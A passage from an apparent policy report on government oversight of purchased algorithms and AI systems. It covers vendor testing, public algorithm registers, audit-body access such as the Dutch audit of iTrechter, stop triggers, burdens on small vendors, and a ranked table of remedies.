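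Good testing does not ensure that an agency fixes the problems found. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the Dutch justice ministry pays ethical hackers to attack its systems. Repeated tests found the same three most common weaknesses: poor network monitoring, unsafe access and unsafe network design. The ministry was willing to test and evidently had competent testers, but it did not act fast enough on their findings. Tying payment to the results would give at least the vendor a reason to act.

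The Federation proposes requiring vendors to supply fact sheets to win or renew a contract. The sheets would work best alongside such a test, because without one an agency would be relying on the vendor's own claims. If the agency checks one claim against its own cases and finds it wrong, it has reason to doubt the others.

### Registers and their compliance record

A public register lists the algorithms an agency uses and what they are for. In theory, it could help whatever the cause of the gap, since journalists, auditors and other buyers would know where to look, but governments have struggled to fill their registers, especially with useful information.

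Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year, so the voluntary period had produced six. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives 125 by April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 from 73 bodies. The duty clearly mattered, but the Open Government Partnership notes that compliance was slow because departments had to search large amounts of data for tools that qualified.

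The government also met a target. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March of that year. Departments drew up that list themselves, so a department that overlooked a tool still met the target. The target also left out the many public bodies attached to departments. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets officials withhold details that would harm someone's commercial interests, and vendors have an interest in a broad reading of that exemption. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but a register could do well on that measure without improving any system.

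The Dutch register is larger. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), 1,450 on June 5, 2026. By then 513 organisations had joined. Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Utrecht 45, but about two in five municipalities had published none, including many that had joined. Registration is not a legal duty, and the state secretary for the interior wrote in 2025 that he did not yet think the time was right to make it one. He had asked the government's internal auditors to test the entries for quality and completeness (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

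Quality is the greater worry. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 study of the Dutch register by Nieuwenhuizen, in which only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights and watchdogs found the information of limited use. Amsterdam's misleading entry for Smart Check shows that even a diligent city can get one wrong. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register. It finds that the entries described the technology but left out the training, judgement and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run it, and warns of a "performative compliance exercise". Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's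 *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Registration targets encourage agencies to file entries that reveal little. The Dutch infrastructure ministry told each of its units to register all its high-risk systems and at least one of its other "impactful" algorithms in 2025, with the rest due by 2026. A unit with thirty of these other algorithms could meet the 2025 target for them by registering the simplest one. The systems an agency leaves out can also matter more than those it registers. According to Peljto and colleagues, critics complained that the first city registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, covered mostly uncontroversial uses and omitted welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

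Nieuwenhuizen did find a clear benefit in registration, because it forced civil servants to think about a system's justification, legal basis and risks. She called the work a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". It helps supervision inside the agency, but it takes time. The Ministerie van SZW, the Dutch social affairs ministry, told parliament that registration uses scarce technical staff who are also needed to modernise its computer systems.

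A few changes would make registers more useful against vendors. Peljto and colleagues relay a recommendation that agencies justify missing information instead of leaving a field empty. An entry could also give the date of the last test on the agency's own data, the pass mark and the score. Outsiders could then quickly see which systems nobody had tested.

### Audit bodies with a right of access

An outside audit is the strongest remedy if leaders prefer not to know, because it does not depend on an agency's willingness to examine itself. The auditor needs a legal right of access to documents, staff and systems. The agency's contract with its vendor has to extend that right to the vendor, because an agency cannot hand over logs it never received.

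The best recent example is from the Netherlands. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they reported, or of a third of the high-risk ones. For its 2026 report on the justice ministry, the court checked 48 risks in one motorway team's use of iTrechter, an algorithm that searches roadside camera data for cars that fit a criminal pattern.

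The police managed most of these risks well or partly. Officers discuss the search profiles often, a public prosecutor approves each one, and none may run for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment, and they had not explicitly justified the use of personal data for about half of the profiles the auditors examined. They had no measures against indirect discrimination, which can arise when a pattern of innocent driving is more common in one group. They had also spent five years planning to replace the outdated software.

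The most telling finding was that the police do not record what the alerts from the motorway team's profiles lead to. They therefore cannot say how many alerts officers follow up, or how many of those turn out to be justified. The police had approvals, expiry dates and regular meetings but still did not know whether the system worked, which is the means–ends gap that Bromley and Powell describe. Checking the procedures alone would not have revealed this. The court raised a similar point about customs in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026). It called for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses for export checks, and said that nobody could establish how far the checks prevent misuse of the goods abroad.

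Audits like this are slow and few. At 20 systems a year, auditors would need more than 70 years to cover a register of 1,450. They have to choose systems by risk, and adding a few at random would keep the owners of low-risk systems alert. Audits also come after the purchase, when leaving the vendor is already costly.

The state secretary's letter sets out a broader plan. Independent IT auditors would judge whether an organisation meets a common framework for algorithms, and its leaders would answer to the elected council for the result. This could cover far more systems, but the audit could also become a certificate that leaders display and councillors do not read, especially if the framework gives more weight to complete documents than to correct answers.

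### Making it safe to stop

Ending a failing project brings a leader bad press immediately, while letting it run may leave the bad press to a successor. Xavier proposes that agencies set triggers in advance, so that a certain pattern of incidents automatically leads to an independent review or a suspension. The housing department might agree to switch off the assistant if fewer than 90 percent of the answers marked in a month were correct. The director could then explain the shutdown as following a rule, without admitting an error of judgement. iTrechter's profiles similarly expire after a year unless somebody makes the case for them again.

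Budget rules can also affect whether a department stops a project. Suppose the department has $900,000 for the year and ends the project after three months, having spent $225,000. If it has to return the other $675,000, the director has a reason to continue. If the budget office let her keep half of that for the phone line, she would have much less reason to do so. GAO's recommendation that agencies record lessons from AI purchases could also help, because the department could then show what it learned from a stopped project.

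This remedy addresses prestige and makes it possible to reverse the pilots that the learning view depends on. It helps less where the vendor has made leaving expensive. An agency could adopt it for show by setting triggers that will never be met, or by ending a trivial pilot each year to appear disciplined. Expiry dates also do little if renewal becomes automatic. The police do not record what the motorway team's alerts lead to, so officers have only their experience to go on when they renew a profile.

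### Delay and the advantage of large vendors

Every requirement above takes time, and some of the delay would hurt the public. If the housing assistant would save 4,000 callers a month twenty minutes each, holding it back for three months means tenants spend 4,000 more hours on the phone. The work also falls on the few people who could otherwise be testing, as the Dutch social affairs ministry pointed out about registration.

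Requirements can also favour large vendors. The Federation puts the median value of more than 600 state contracts in a 2023 dataset at about $1 million. If the paperwork for a bid cost $40,000, that would be 4 percent of a $1 million contract but 40 percent of a $100,000 one. A large company would have a compliance office to handle the paperwork, while a start-up might not bid.

Tests help small firms compete, whereas paperwork makes it harder. Buyers who cannot judge quality fall back on reputation, which favours well-known companies. A test on 500 real questions lets an unknown firm beat a famous one, and it takes the firm little work if the agency does the marking. A standard fact sheet would also spare small firms from answering the same questions in fifty different formats. To limit delay, the department can measure its baseline and write its test questions while it waits for bids.

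Not every requirement is worth keeping. A form that could not change any decision takes staff time and keeps small vendors out for no benefit, so agencies should drop it. If a government has the resources to enforce only one requirement, a test will do more than a register entry.

### Systems that no agency should buy

Some critics would go further and rule out certain systems altogether. One argument is that a child-protection office could never fully check a system that advises it which families to visit, even with more staff, so no agency could pass the capacity test for such a system. An agency that accepted this argument would refuse the purchase and keep the decision with people it can question.

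The other argument is moral and applies even to accurate systems. People may object to a camera network that singles out drivers because their journeys resemble a criminal's. Better checking does not answer this objection, which a parliament should settle.

Caseworkers also make mistakes, as they did in Amsterdam, and that is a good reason to audit them as strictly as software. It is a weaker reason to buy the software, because a caseworker's mistaken habit affects only her own cases, while a model applies the same mistake to everyone. An agency that refuses a system can still learn from trying a model on closed cases.

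Agencies can evade a ban on a decision system by relabelling it "decision support" and having an official approve every recommendation. The dispute over whether the Small Business Administration's fraud tool counted as high-impact shows how much can depend on a category that managers apply to their own project.

### How the remedies rank

No study has compared these remedies, so the ranking below is a judgement. It favours remedies that would help whichever view of the oversight gap is right.

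| Rank | Remedy | If adoption for show weakens oversight | If adoption builds oversight | If vendors and thin staffing cause the gap | Helps under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests on held-back data | Produces a result that is hard to explain away | Gives staff results to learn from | Replaces the vendor's figures, at a cost in staff time | Yes |
| 2 | Capacity test before purchase | Delays the launch until testers exist | Keeps the people who learn, if small pilots face a lighter test | Acts directly on staffing and exit | Yes |
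| 3 | Audit bodies with access | Works without the agency's goodwill | Publishes lessons, slowly | Brings in experts, for a few systems | Yes |
| 4 | Written need and baseline | Strong | Strong | Supports a refusal to pay but adds no staff | Partly |
| 5 | Shared evaluation teams | Weak, because leaders can avoid them | Pools lessons, though local staff may learn less | Strong | Partly |
| 6 | Rewards for stopping | Strong | Makes pilots reversible | Weak while leaving is expensive | Partly |
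| 7 | Public registers | Weak, and a full register can itself impress | Prompts some reflection | Weak | No |

Refusing a system outright has no place in the ranking, because it avoids the need for oversight instead of improving it.

An agency should introduce these remedies in a different order. The written need comes first, because a test without one has no pass mark, and because it takes days of work while the others take months. Shared teams would rise to second or third place in a country made up mostly of small municipalities, since few of these could pass a capacity test alone. Registers would also rise if their entries had to include test scores, because an auditor with time for 20 systems could then start with those that had no scores.
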